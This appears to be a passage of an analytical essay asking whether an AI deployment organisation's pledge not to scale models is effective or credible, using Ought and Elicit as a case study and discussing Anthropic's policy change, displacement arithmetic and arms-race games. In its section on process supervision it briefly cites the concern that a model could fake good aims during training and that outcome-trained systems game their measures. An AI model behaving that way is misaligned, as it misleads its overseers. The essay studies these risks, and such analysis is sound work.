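# Applying AI models without building stronger ones: is it a credible safety commitment?

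## What a policy of not scaling promises, and the two questions it raises

A no-scaling policy is an organisation's rule that it will apply existing AI models and not build more capable ones. Some organisations present such a rule, or a habit that looks like one, as a contribution to safety. The reasoning is that if the gravest risks come with more capable models, a firm that builds none does not add to them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives three examples of such risks: help with chemical or biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

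What the rule forbids is less obvious than it sounds, because "building a model" covers several kinds of work, and different companies do them.

### From training run to product

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer trains it by having it predict the next fragment of text, over an enormous body of writing, and correcting the numbers after each error. The result is a foundation model. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition that writes guidance for AI companies, defines this as a large base model that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

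Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more computing power, data or parameters. In a chapter for the OECD, the founders of the research lab Ought explain that the error rate of language models has fallen smoothly as all three grew, provided none of them limited the others. They also describe jumps in behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-2 could not continue a short list that paired definitions with words, and wrote nonsense such as "A firestorm later". GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, followed the pattern and produced "Catalyst".

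Post-training is the further training of a model after its initial training. Fine-tuning, for instance, shows the model many examples of a task done well, while reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people or programs rate highly. Developers post-train their models before release, and customers can often do it again for their own purposes.

A working product also needs software around the model, such as prompts, a search tool, memory, and a plan that splits a job into several calls. This software, called scaffolding or a harness, can change what the model achieves without changing its weights. Every call requires inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it.

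Partnership on AI (2024) has also mapped who does what for open models, whose weights anyone may download. Hardware and cloud companies supply the computing power, and data providers supply the text. Model providers train and distribute the model, other firms fine-tune it for a particular field, and others build it into systems that they offer to users. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells access, but the jobs are the same. One company may do several of them, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and sells ChatGPT.

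Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A deployment organisation is one whose business or mission is putting models to use, whoever trained them. It usually works at the end of this chain, building scaffolding and serving users, but it can also do the step before, post-training.

Ought is a non-profit whose staff worried about AI risk and deliberately chose to apply models rather than build stronger ones. It calls building products one of the best ways to affect AI safety. Around 2018 it ran experiments in which people stood in for future AI systems. In 2021 it began building Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers, summarises them and extracts data from them. Ought argues that AI is safer when it works through steps people can inspect than when it is trained only on final results. In September 2023 it spun Elicit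 off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter (Ought, 2023). By then Elicit reported more than 200,000 users a month.

### Four promises under one name

A deployment organisation that says "we only apply existing models" could mean any of four things.

| Promise | What the organisation gives up | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| No training from scratch | Making its own large model out of raw data | Fine-tune, scaffold and buy any model on the market |
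| No post-training | Changing the weights of an existing model | Add scaffolding and spend more inference compute |
| No passing the frontier | Producing a system more capable than the best in existence | Use any method, training included, so long as the result stays behind |
| No upgrading | Moving to stronger models as suppliers release them | Get more out of the models it already has |

Not training from scratch is the version of the policy closest to what Ought and Elicit do. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded both, said in a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, that their approach was never to train a foundation model to do more. He described the approach as "let's build a scaffolding such that we can deploy powerful models to good ends".

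Ought did, however, take up post-training early. According to *Elicit*, its progress report of April 2022, the lab was among the first users of GPT-3 fine-tuning. Elicit had to answer a researcher's question in one sentence drawn from a paper's abstract, and GPT-3, working from a few examples in its prompt, often wrote sentences that were irrelevant or that the abstract did not support. Fine-tuning made the sentences clearer and more relevant but at first made the problem of unsupported claims worse. Further rounds on better data reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, a rate the lab called unacceptable. In early 2023 an intern trained an open-source model to summarise abstracts according to a written list of what a good summary contains, and had it in production within days. This training made the model more capable at summarising abstracts, as intended, but it could not compete with frontier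 models as a general system. A promise not to build "more capable models" does not settle such cases unless it specifies how capability is measured.

A promise not to pass the frontier would have conflicted with Ought's research aims. In comments posted under the name stuhlmueller in *My notes for managees at Ought*, the co-founder wrote that the lab wanted to push its method "to the limits of current language models". The method was to break a large task into small steps, and he hoped it would equal or exceed what a single model trained end to end could do. The hope was that well-organised calls to existing models would do better than those models alone, which is a way of passing the frontier through scaffolding. Nobody at Ought proposed to train a giant model for this.

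It is at least possible to write down this kind of ceiling. METR drafted its template for companies that train models behind the frontier, and it defines "behind" by test scores. The company fills in a maximum for each test, set well below the scores of human experts and leading models. For a set of questions about biology laboratory protocols, for instance, the template lists 79% for human experts and 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o as points of comparison. If a model reaches the maximum, the company moves to heavier testing and stronger safeguards, and halts only if it cannot put these in place. METR's example also fixes the frontier at early 2024, so the ceiling does not rise when a rival releases something better. If the ceiling were defined as "the best that exists", a firm could keep to it for years while its own systems grew steadily stronger. A deployment organisation that applied a dated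 ceiling to everything it runs would eventually have to turn down its suppliers' new models, and would then have made the promise not to upgrade as well.

Ought wanted the reverse of that last promise. When it spun off Elicit, its board wrote that it may be important to keep AI's ability to help people find good answers "as advanced as technologically feasible at any moment in time". In its 2022 progress report, Ought was already confident that models would improve, and it saw its job as making good use of whatever capacity was available.

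### A company that never trains a large model

Elicit's later history shows how much these promises can differ. A literature-search company can leave all foundation-model training to others and still adopt much stronger AI every few months.

Elicit began with GPT-2 and other early text generators, and after GPT-3 its founders came to believe that a general research assistant was feasible. With GPT-4, it could extract data from tables. Stuhlmüller and his co-founder Jungwon Byun told Latent Space that by 2024 the company was running its own tests every couple of months, and whenever a new model appeared, to see whether a newer model outperformed the one in use. It sent roughly as many queries to open models as to closed ones, but spent more on closed models because it used them where no open model was capable enough.

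In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the founders described how Elicit had changed since 2024, when it offered paper search and summaries. It first automated the systematic review, a fixed sequence of searching, screening, extracting and writing, and then added research agents that carry out long and varied tasks. Stuhlmüller had recently given it one of his old workshop papers, and it redid the paper's computational experiments in about ten minutes. The change came from both the suppliers' models and Elicit's own software. The company had spent much of the preceding year rebuilding its system around agents and designing a small programming language for them.

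Choosing models had become part of what Elicit sold. When Elicit compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Opus extracted data more accurately, while Gemini did better by at least 5% on the share of claims that the evidence directly supported. Elicit was using Gemini in its product two months before the interview, but Stuhlmüller did not know whether it still was. Users do not choose the model themselves. He said they mostly pay for Elicit's work in finding out which model is good at what.

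None of this breaks a promise, since Elicit made none. But a customer or regulator would have been badly wrong to conclude from "we do not train frontier models" that the AI Elicit used was not getting stronger.

### What organisations have put in writing

A practice is what an organisation has done so far, and a preference is what it would choose if other things were equal. Only a pledge commits it to refrain from something when other things are not equal. Ought and Elicit have published statements of practice and preference, but no pledge. Elicit says in its safety statement that it favours systems "built out of bounded components over large black-box models", but it does not promise never to train or scale such a model. In Ought's *AMA*, an open question session in August 2022, staff conceded that the best answer to some product problems "could just be to scale up the models". Asked about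 speeding up AI in general, Ought accepted that Elicit made a "non-zero contribution" to AI capabilities, but expected the benefits to be larger and said it would adjust its plans if the harms turned out to outweigh them. That is sensible, but it leaves Ought to judge when the condition is met and to decide what to do then.

A brief search found no explicit no-scaling pledge by any deployment organisation, though one may exist in a charter or an investor agreement that the search missed. It did find pledges by companies that build models. Those in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) apply, where they concern particular models, only to generative models more powerful overall than the frontier models of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They cover how a company handles such a model and assume that it will build one. A second round, in the White House's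 *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), recognised that a company's responsibilities depend on its role in the life of a model, but its general terms do not commit companies that only apply models to leave training to others.

Some AI companies have promised to stop development under certain conditions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not control or mitigate its risks, according to AI Business' *Microsoft, Amazon, IBM Pledge to Publish AI Safety Measures for Models* (2024). Anthropic had a similar rule. As industry critic Sarah Myers West describes it in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, the company would stop building its tools if it believed they had outrun its ability to control them. Anthropic has since weakened the rule, as the title indicates. Conditional promises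 like these permit scaling until a danger appears, whereas a no-scaling policy would forbid it from the start, so nobody would need to agree that the danger had come.

### Effect and credibility

If a deployment organisation did write the pledge, the pledge's value would depend on two questions. The question of effect is whether keeping the pledge would leave the world at less risk than never making it. The question of credibility is whether outsiders have reason to expect the organisation to keep it. Economists call a commitment credible when others would notice a breach and the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking its word.

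A promise can be credible and still have little effect. In August 2022 Ought had ten staff, and the four funders listed in EA Forum's *Ought* had given it about $9 million in all. It was in no position to train a frontier model from scratch and had no plan to, so everyone could have believed a promise never to do so, but the promise would have changed almost nothing.

The reverse case is a frontier developer that has the chips, money and staff to train its next model but announces that it will only apply its current one. Keeping that promise might have a considerable effect, depending on what its rivals did. But each new release by a competitor would make the promise harder to keep, and the company could resume training at any time.

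If Elicit promised not to upgrade, it would give up a large part of what its customers pay for, so outsiders would have good reason to doubt the promise. Whether keeping the promise lowered any risk would depend on how much Elicit's business matters to the companies that train the models.

A no-scaling promise also has to remain credible when the organisation changes. In the 2022 question session, a member of Ought guessed that the team would find it harder to balance research against product if it were a for-profit. Thirteen months later, Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a for-profit company and transferred most of its staff there. The board had respectable reasons, and independent advisers valued the property. But a no-scaling promise made by the non-profit in 2022 would have bound the new company only if the sale terms had included it.

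The two questions are connected when a promise is meant to influence other people. A firm that hopes its rivals will follow its example gains nothing from a pledge they don't believe, even if it keeps the pledge. If the benefit comes only from the firm's own restraint, nobody else needs to believe the promise, and the firm doesn't even need to announce it.

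## The case that applying existing models is the safer course

People who would rather apply AI models than build them usually expect a catastrophe to come from a system that has capabilities no earlier system had and is run before anyone knows how to control it.

### Danger at the frontier

Nate Soares (2023), in *Request*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to control advanced AI. He expects everyone to die if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) before researchers understand what they are doing. AGI is roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Soares thinks humanity must build it eventually, so he did not ask for a permanent stop. He suggested that people who enjoy working on AI could meanwhile try to find out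 why current systems perform as well as they do.

A reader asked Soares about plans that might hasten AGI but also help to control it. ARC Evals (later METR) had tested GPT-4, and its tests may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that made the model plan and carry out tasks in a loop. The reader guessed that this had hastened AGI by a few weeks at most. Soares answered that he objected to people pushing the frontier "by your own hands and for that direct purpose", not to every action that might advance it.

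That clarification allows for deployment organisations and much else. Another reader complained that nobody reading the post would recognise themselves in it, because anyone can call their capabilities work a regrettable side effect. Soares had already granted that some people would rationalise like this, but thought enough others were openly advancing AI to make the request worthwhile. This seems fair as advice to an individual, but it is weaker as a company policy, because outsiders cannot see a company's purposes and a stronger system is equally dangerous whatever its builders intended.

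In the same thread, a job-seeker who had struggled to find safety work asked whether other jobs were acceptable, including building web interfaces at OpenAI, working for a hedge fund that invests in AI, and joining a company that trains no models but earns money for OpenAI. A commenter advised working on applications of existing AI, because "advancing the frontier is the dangerous part", and warned against interface or infrastructure work at a company that advances capabilities.

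The two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile. An interface developer at OpenAI doesn't train models, so the objection must be that the job helps a company that does. But a firm that buys OpenAI's models also helps the company, by paying it. The commenter did not explain why only the first kind of help matters.

*AI capabilities vs AI products* (2023) distinguishes "AI capabilities companies", which advance the state of the art, from "AI product companies", which only use it. Its example of a product is an app that counts calories from photographs of meals. The app's founder writes instructions in English for a model that someone else trained, and it is hard to see how this hastens human extinction. One reader agreed that such companies do not meaningfully raise the risk of extinction. The reader also thought that future safety researchers should not learn their trade by advancing capabilities,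 but saw no harm in their learning it by working on products.

The writer was less sure, and answered "I don't know" to the question of whether someone who fears AI should found a product company. Besides the money that reaches model suppliers, the writer worried about what the founder's would-be competitors would do instead. If the founder builds a calorie app, the person who would have built it makes a fitness coach, the person who would have made the fitness coach automates middle managers, and the person who would have done that takes a senior research job at OpenAI. The writer doubted that people change their plans so quickly, and the argument does require every step to happen. But the writer also thought that a founder who loses out is more likely to move into capabilities than into safety, as long as capabilities work pays more.

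80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* gives a better reason for treating products differently. The career-advice charity asked 22 specialists whether people who worry about AI should take jobs that advance it, and eleven replied. One suggested asking whether the work removes an obstacle to AGI. The clearest cases are improvements that make it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, such as better architectures, training algorithms or hardware. Making an existing model more useful doesn't necessarily deepen that understanding, which the respondent described as a key driver of the risk that a model pursues aims of its own. Applying machine learning to a practical problem therefore deserves less scrutiny, because it probably affects that problem more than it affects AGI.

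Another of the advisers would accept a job at a company that stays away from the frontier of AI capabilities, but only if it keeps its research closed, attracts no newcomers to the field and avoids making AI companies look like good investments. A successful product company will struggle to meet the last condition. Elicit is too small for its example to have drawn much investment into AI, but a company that only applies existing models can still show investors how profitable AI can be.

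Some people dispute that it is safer to hold off on building stronger models. One reader of Soares's post argued that researchers should advance capabilities now, while computing power still limits them. If they waited while chips improved, progress might later come too suddenly for safety researchers to catch up. An adviser to 80,000 Hours made a similar point about money: if companies spend more on training now, they have less room to increase spending abruptly when AGI is near. A commenter replied that the chip argument depends on guessing which shortage will limit progress first, and that the world may already have enough computing power for a sudden leap once someone finds the right method. Nobody in the exchange offered measurements. If the argument for going faster is right, a no-scaling policy could leave the world slightly worse off even if everyone follows it.

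Another defence of focusing on products has nothing to do with extinction. In 2024 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed what he saw as AI companies' shift from scaling and pursuing AGI towards cost and customers, because he wanted language models to become everyday building blocks. The companies nevertheless kept releasing stronger models. Someone who thinks larger models are harmless would accept his reason, but because it doesn't depend on larger models being dangerous, it gives a company no grounds for promising never to build one.

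### Ought's case for small steps

A person could accept everything Soares wrote and still stay out of AI, but Ought had a reason to build something. In its 2022 theory of change, Ought placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end is process supervision, in which people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step. At the other is end-to-end training, in which a developer rewards good final results without specifying how the system should reach them.

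Ought argued that, in the short term, good outcome data often does not exist. A developer can quickly measure whether users click on something, but nobody can score a thirty-year forecast in time to train on it, though people can judge the reasoning behind it today. In the long term, Ought feared that systems trained on a measure of success would learn to game the measure. It also expected either approach to be hard to replace once developers had settled on it, especially training on outcomes, so it thought the work was urgent.

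During its question session in August 2022, Ought illustrated the method with a question that researchers often ask about medical trials: "Was this a double-blind study?" In such a study, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting which treatment, so the system considers the two groups separately. For the participants, it splits the question into whether the trial used a placebo and whether the people taking it could tell. To answer the placebo question, it finds the paragraphs that discuss placebos, then checks whether a single paragraph reports that one was used. At this level, a model receives a short passage and a narrow question, and it returns a degree of confidence along with the phrases that support its answer.

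Suppose the system wrongly reports that a trial was not double-blind. A user can check the smaller answers behind that conclusion and might find that the model overlooked a sentence about a placebo. The mistake may also lie in how the question was broken down. Some double-blind trials compare two real drugs and use no placebo, so every smaller answer could be correct and the conclusion still wrong. The user can find this mistake too, but only by knowing something about trials and examining the questions as well as the answers. A model trained end to end would give a yes or a no, perhaps with an explanation that does not match how it reached the answer.

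Ought thought that small parts would be safer as well as easier to audit. Its staff cited an argument by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, that when developers optimise a whole system on human ratings, those ratings cannot distinguish a system with the right aims from one that fakes them during training. Ought therefore avoided training all the parts together towards one final score. Each part could be a smaller model, with less capacity to hold knowledge or plans that people cannot see. Narrow tasks also make it easier to collect realistic examples for feedback and to search for inputs that make a model fail. Staff called this approach "interpretability-by-construction".

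An unconvinced participant asked why short running times or human feedback would make an opaque part safe but not a whole opaque system. The participant added that a collection of harmless parts might still be very effective at something its users never intended. Ought replied that the difference is one of degree, since checking becomes easier as models get smaller and tasks clearer. It conceded that it could not avoid end-to-end training entirely. Its long-term case also did not rest on Elicit only giving advice, because staff saw little difference between advising and acting once a system reaches AGI.

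Elicit's move to its suppliers' leading models has weakened the argument from small parts. The company can still arrange its model calls so that people can inspect them, but it has no say in how the suppliers train the models. Like any deployment organisation in this position, it must trust the suppliers for what happens inside each part.

Breaking up a task can also reduce accuracy. If a conclusion depends on six steps, each right 95% of the time independently of the others, all six will be right only about 74% of the time. Ought planned to catch some errors by having additional models verify the steps. Even so, a single large model might do better on some tasks, and few customers would choose a less accurate tool because it was easier to inspect.

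For this reason, Ought wanted to build a working product, not only write papers. Elicit was to be an "existence proof" that some complex tasks have a better solution, and Ought hoped others would copy it out of self-interest, whether or not they cared about safety. In its safety statement, Elicit describes how the approach might spread. Users would learn to demand transparency and control, other companies would learn to provide them, and the developers of the underlying models would then have a reason to support both.

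Having a product also helped the lab choose what to study. In its earlier experiments with human stand-ins, the lab had no particular use in mind when it decided whether people should break down essays, exam questions or film reviews. When an experiment failed, staff could not tell whether the method was wrong or the task was unsuitable.

Elicit's use is incomplete proof that decomposition can compete with end-to-end training. By August 2022, according to Ought, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, about 10,000 used it each month, and users said it saved them one to two hours a week. This is good evidence that researchers wanted the product, but the figures would be the same if users cared only about fast answers and never inspected the steps. A fuller proof would require comparing both methods on the same tasks, with similar models. Ought could name researchers at New York University,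 OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in the approach, although their interest may not have come from Elicit.

### Speeding up protective uses

Ought's argument is mainly about how to build a system, while *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) is more about what the system is for. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that some uses of AI would lower the chance of a catastrophe, and that people should develop these uses sooner than the market would. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and thanked Ought's co-founder Stuhlmüller, among others, for comments and conversations.

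Some of the uses they have in mind, such as forecasting tools and reliable automated fact-checking, would help people see problems coming. Others would help rivals reach agreements and keep them. For instance, an automated inspector might confirm that a country was complying with a treaty without leaking its other secrets. The paper also covers tools for particular dangers, including software that screens for pandemic pathogens and systems that automate AI safety research. The pair acknowledge that some of these tools could do harm, for instance if a small group used better coordination to seize or keep power.

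Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's argument depends on timing. Suppose developers need eight years to build a dangerous kind of system, and researchers need nine to learn how to control it. If a new tool lets only the researchers work 25% faster, they finish in a little over seven years, before the system is built. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest gain could change the outcome by changing which group finishes first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect many gains to be modest, perhaps only weeks or months where a use is obviously profitable.

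A deployment organisation could use most of the recommended methods. It could collect examples of past decision-making errors and use them to train a model that warns people of similar ones. It could also write tests for negotiation tools, build scaffolding, or improve an interface so that public bodies would adopt a tool they currently ignore. Scaffolding may be worth building even if the next model makes it obsolete, provided it helps during a critical period.

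An organisation can follow this advice without training a large model, but the advice gives it no reason to avoid training one. A frontier developer could do the same things while training its next system. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want protective tools to be ready as soon as the underlying models can support them, so an organisation that took their advice would want to adopt stronger models as they appeared and could hardly promise not to, even if it promised never to train one.

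*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for speeding up good uses of AI rather than slowing down bad ones. Anyone can start work on a helpful tool without permission, and most people will welcome it. Slowing down a technology means opposing people who expect to profit from it, and if some are persuaded to stop, others may take their place.

The profit motive also creates a difficulty for their proposal. If a protective tool would sell, someone will probably build it soon, so a safety-minded organisation that builds it first only makes it available a little earlier. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this and suggest choosing uses that the market neglects, or moments when a short lead matters. By those criteria, a general literature-search tool looks like a middling choice, because it has paying customers and, as a participant in Ought's question session observed, many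 start-ups had already tried to build AI for researchers.

### Whether a research assistant also helps to build stronger AI

People who train stronger models also read papers and plan experiments. In a 2022 comment on Ought's theory of change, a reader asked whether Elicit would speed up capabilities research, possibly more than safety research, and whether it would make careless or selfish organisations more competent.

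Ought replied that it expected Elicit to reduce the risk overall. It expected Elicit to lead to more and better thinking about catastrophic risks, shift machine learning towards methods that are easier to align with human intentions, and make some contribution to capabilities. It argued that Elicit would contribute a lot to capabilities only if it were extremely useful, in which case it should be extremely useful for safety too. Ought added that it would concentrate on safety-related research, especially conceptual work, and admitted that it was "not doing this very well today".

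The reasoning is appealing but does not establish the conclusion. Let *u* stand for how useful Elicit is, and suppose that all three effects grow in proportion to it. The overall benefit is then *u*(*A* + *B* − *C*), where *A* and *B* are the two gains and *C* is the contribution to capabilities, each per unit of usefulness. A larger *u* increases the magnitude of the total but cannot change its sign. If *C* exceeds *A* + *B*, Elicit does more net harm as it becomes more useful. Ought needed evidence that the gains outweigh the contribution to capabilities, beyond the fact that they rise together.

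Elicit is also unlikely to be equally useful in every field. In 2022 it searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. Much conceptual work on AI risk appeared on forums instead, as did Ought's own theory of change, so Elicit presumably served conceptual safety researchers less well than scientists who publish in journals. However, progress in capabilities often comes from running experiments, and a tool that summarised papers could help only a little with those. This supported Ought's case at the time, but it is a weaker argument now that Elicit's agents can run computational experiments themselves.

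Even if Elicit did help both fields equally, the gains might not cancel out. In the earlier example, safety researchers needed nine years and developers needed eight. If both work 25% faster, safety takes 7.2 years and the dangerous system 6.4, so the protection still comes too late. A law that takes seven years to pass, whatever tools researchers use, would have arrived in time before the speed-up but comes too late after it. One adviser to 80,000 Hours made the related point that some safety problems take years of sequential work, so faster progress in capabilities uses up time that researchers need.

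The shift in methods, Ought's effect (b), is even less likely to grow as fast as Elicit's usefulness. It depends on other developers copying the way Elicit works, and a customer can save hours with Elicit without knowing or caring how it reaches an answer. Elicit could become important to AI researchers without influencing how they build their systems.

Ought made a better argument in the same reply, saying it would be surprised if Elicit helped capabilities much compared with the tools and organisations that pursue them deliberately. The figures from 2022 support this. Saving one or two hours in a forty-hour week frees 2.5% to 5% of a researcher's time, and the 10,000 monthly users cannot all have been building AI. Elicit's contribution to capabilities was therefore probably tiny, and its direct contribution to safety research probably was too, unless safety researchers used it unusually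 heavily.

Records of who used Elicit, and for what, would help to settle the question. In the discussion of Soares's request, a commenter proposed a similar test for safety research, measuring both safety and general capability to see which a new technique improves. The equivalent for Elicit would be the share of its use that went to safety research and the share that went to capabilities research. Ought promised to monitor use. It also said that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product, but this no longer applied once Elicit became a for-profit company. *AI capabilities vs AI products* had asked whether a safety-minded founder would sell only to the right people, and whether investors would allow it.

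Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider separately for each use whether applying AI would hasten AGI. A negotiation tool has little to do with building AI, so it could hasten AGI only by attracting investment and enthusiasm, and it might delay AGI slightly by drawing talented people away from other AI work. They expect the net effect to be very small. Automating research in one field is a harder case, because the methods may carry over to other fields. In such cases they would weigh the benefit of having the tool early against any benefit of AGI arriving later. A general research assistant is also a harder case, so their argument better supports a deployment organisation that works on negotiation tools or pathogen screening.

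## The objection that other developers will build the models anyway

If a company declines to train a stronger model, another developer may still build it. Rivals can hire the engineers, rent the chips and serve the customers that the company would have had. The company may also be leaving the dangerous work to less careful developers and giving up whatever influence it had over how they do it.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applied the objection to countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also asked the industry to slow down, so he evidently thinks a developer can go more slowly without handing the field to others, but can't leave it.

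### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing models, which took effect on 24 February 2026. That version dropped Anthropic's promise to stop development if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

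Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

If every leading lab adopted Anthropic's condition about a lead, and none had a significant lead, none of them would have to pause. A company level with its rivals cannot stop for a while without losing its place, as a company far ahead could. But when several labs are level, each can point to the others as its reason for carrying on.

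Amodei has since written, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This condition does not depend on what rivals do. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects the company to notice if that stopped being true.

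### How much work moves to rivals

When one developer gives up frontier work, others may do some of it instead. The share they take up is called displacement, *L*. If the firm would otherwise have done an amount *q* of frontier work, its restraint reduces the total by *q*(1 − *L*). The table applies this formula to three firms, using invented numbers on a scale where a leading lab does 100 units of frontier work a year.

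| Firm | Work it would have done (*q*) | Share others take up (*L*) | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A literature-search company that would never have trained a large model | 0 | Any value | 0 |
| A well-funded company about to start training its own | 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A leading lab that stops | 100 | 0.6 | 40 |

The objection only has force against firms whose restraint could have made a difference. The literature-search company was never going to build stronger models, so its policy leaves no work for rivals to take up, but it also doesn't reduce the development of those models. Ought was roughly in this position in 2022.

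The would-be entrant makes a real sacrifice by staying out, but the effect depends on what limits the industry. If chips or engineers with rare skills are scarce, other developers will buy the chips and hire the engineers that the entrant would have used, and *L* will be close to 1. *L* will be lower if the entrant would have brought in something new, such as money from investors who liked that particular team and would otherwise have bought property.

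When a leading lab stops, its rivals probably cannot take over all its work at once, because they are already using the chips and staff they have. Over a few years they can grow, hire the lab's researchers and win its customers. So *L* should rise with time, and an estimate that is right for a six-month pause would be too low for a permanent exit.

People who make the objection often talk as if *L* were exactly 1. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) suggests a possible reason. Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, suspects that people who worry about AI treat any force above zero as unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay. She calls this a weak guess and possibly unfair. If *q* is large, an *L* of 0.9 leads to a different conclusion than an *L* of 1.

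*L* can also be below 0 or above 1. If a lab's restraint persuades others to cut back too, *L* is negative. For example, if a lab gives up 100 units and rivals respond by giving up 20, *L* is −0.2 and the total falls by 120. If the lab's exit draws in investors who see an opportunity, and rivals add more work than the lab gave up, *L* is above 1 and the total rises.

### When the careful firm leaves

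The calculation so far assumes that every unit of work is equally dangerous, which Anthropic denies when it defends its policy. Suppose each unit of the firm's work carries a risk *r*, and each unit of its rivals' work a risk *s*. By holding back, the firm removes *qr* of risk and its rivals add *qLs*. Total risk falls only if *L* is smaller than *r*/*s*.

If rivals' work is twice as dangerous as that of the leading lab in the table, the lab removes 100 units of risk by stopping, but its rivals take up 60 units of work and add 120 units of risk. Total risk rises by 20 units even though less frontier work is done. If the rivals' work is only 20% more dangerous, they add 72 units and total risk falls by 28.

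So a lab needs to know how much safer it is than whoever would replace it. If it simply assumes it is twice as careful as the rest, it can justify almost any amount of scaling. But a lab is badly placed to judge, because it sees its own precautions from the inside and its rivals' mostly from published documents. OpenAI admitted in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026, that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

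A careful lab may also make its rivals more careful, which lowers *s* for everybody's work. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says recruitment drives it. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect with customers and the press.

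Setting an example works better for a leading company, according to Amodei, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi thinks this is a poor bargain, because if Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example, it induces others to copy both its racing and its safety standard, which thezvi considers badly inadequate. Amodei also grants that a company can set an example from behind. The need for influence is therefore a reason to stay near the front, but it gives little guidance on how hard a lab should push to be first.

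### Why a follower's exit may not change the date

Adding up the labs' work can be misleading, because much of the danger depends on when someone first builds a particular kind of system. Suppose the leading lab will build one in month 12 and its nearest rival in month 15. If the leader quits, the system arrives three months later, but the rival quitting wouldn't change the date. The delay is at most the gap between the two dates, unless the remaining lab changes its speed.

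In practice nobody knows who will finish first, so a follower's exit can matter a little. Suppose the leader is equally likely to finish in month 10 or month 14, and the follower, independently, in month 11 or month 15. The first finish comes on average in month 11.25 if both are working and in month 12 if only the leader is, so the follower's exit delays it by about three weeks.

If a trailing developer stops building stronger models, the leader may also change its pace. With no close rival, it can take longer to test before it trains or releases its next model. This easing of competitive pressure is the main way a trailing developer could delay the most advanced models by leaving. But the leader may instead hire that developer's staff, rent its chips and finish sooner. The outcome depends on whether competition or resources determine the leader's pace, and it could differ from year to year.

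### Scaling first and stopping later

If a lead allows a lab to be careful, perhaps a careful lab should try to gain one. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, argues that such a developer should scale early and use its lead for safety work later. Grace found a similar view when she collected people's reasons for not slowing AI down. On that view, safety work goes best just before someone builds the dangerous system, so the best plan may be to get as close as possible to building it, then stop and do the safety work.

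A lab with a four-month lead has a reason to delay its pause until just before its models become very dangerous. It could then spend the four months studying systems close to the ones it fears, and use those systems to help with the research. If it paused now, while its models are too weak to be very dangerous, it would spend the whole lead on systems that may not resemble the ones it fears.

But the lab has to get the lead, keep it, recognise when it has reached the brink, and stop when its models are worth the most. Leads also seem to be short. Amodei wrote in his November essay that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (passage reproduced on LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

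Scaling also does harm if it speeds up other developers. Suppose the careful lab's early push brings the dangerous system forward by six months and gives the lab a four-month lead. The world has then lost two months overall, and the plan helps only if four months of research just before the dangerous system arrives are worth more than six months of earlier research. They may well be, but people who make this argument need to show it, because safety researchers everywhere could have used the earlier months, while the later ones would mainly benefit researchers inside one company.

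This argument doesn't help a deployment organisation decide whether to keep applying existing models, because it has no lead over other developers to use. The argument would be a reason for it to become a frontier developer, or for its staff to join one, but a late entrant would have to catch up with the leaders before it had any lead to save for later.

### Whether it is an arms race

People who raise this objection often picture an arms race, in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. Grace examined this idea with simple two-player games. In the game that represents an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other player's ten units. Each player gains by building, even though both would be better off if neither did.

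She then changed the game to resemble AI as pessimists see it. If anyone builds, there is some chance that everyone loses ten units. If they survive, the arms race goes on as before. With a 50% chance of disaster, one player's expected results are these:

| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

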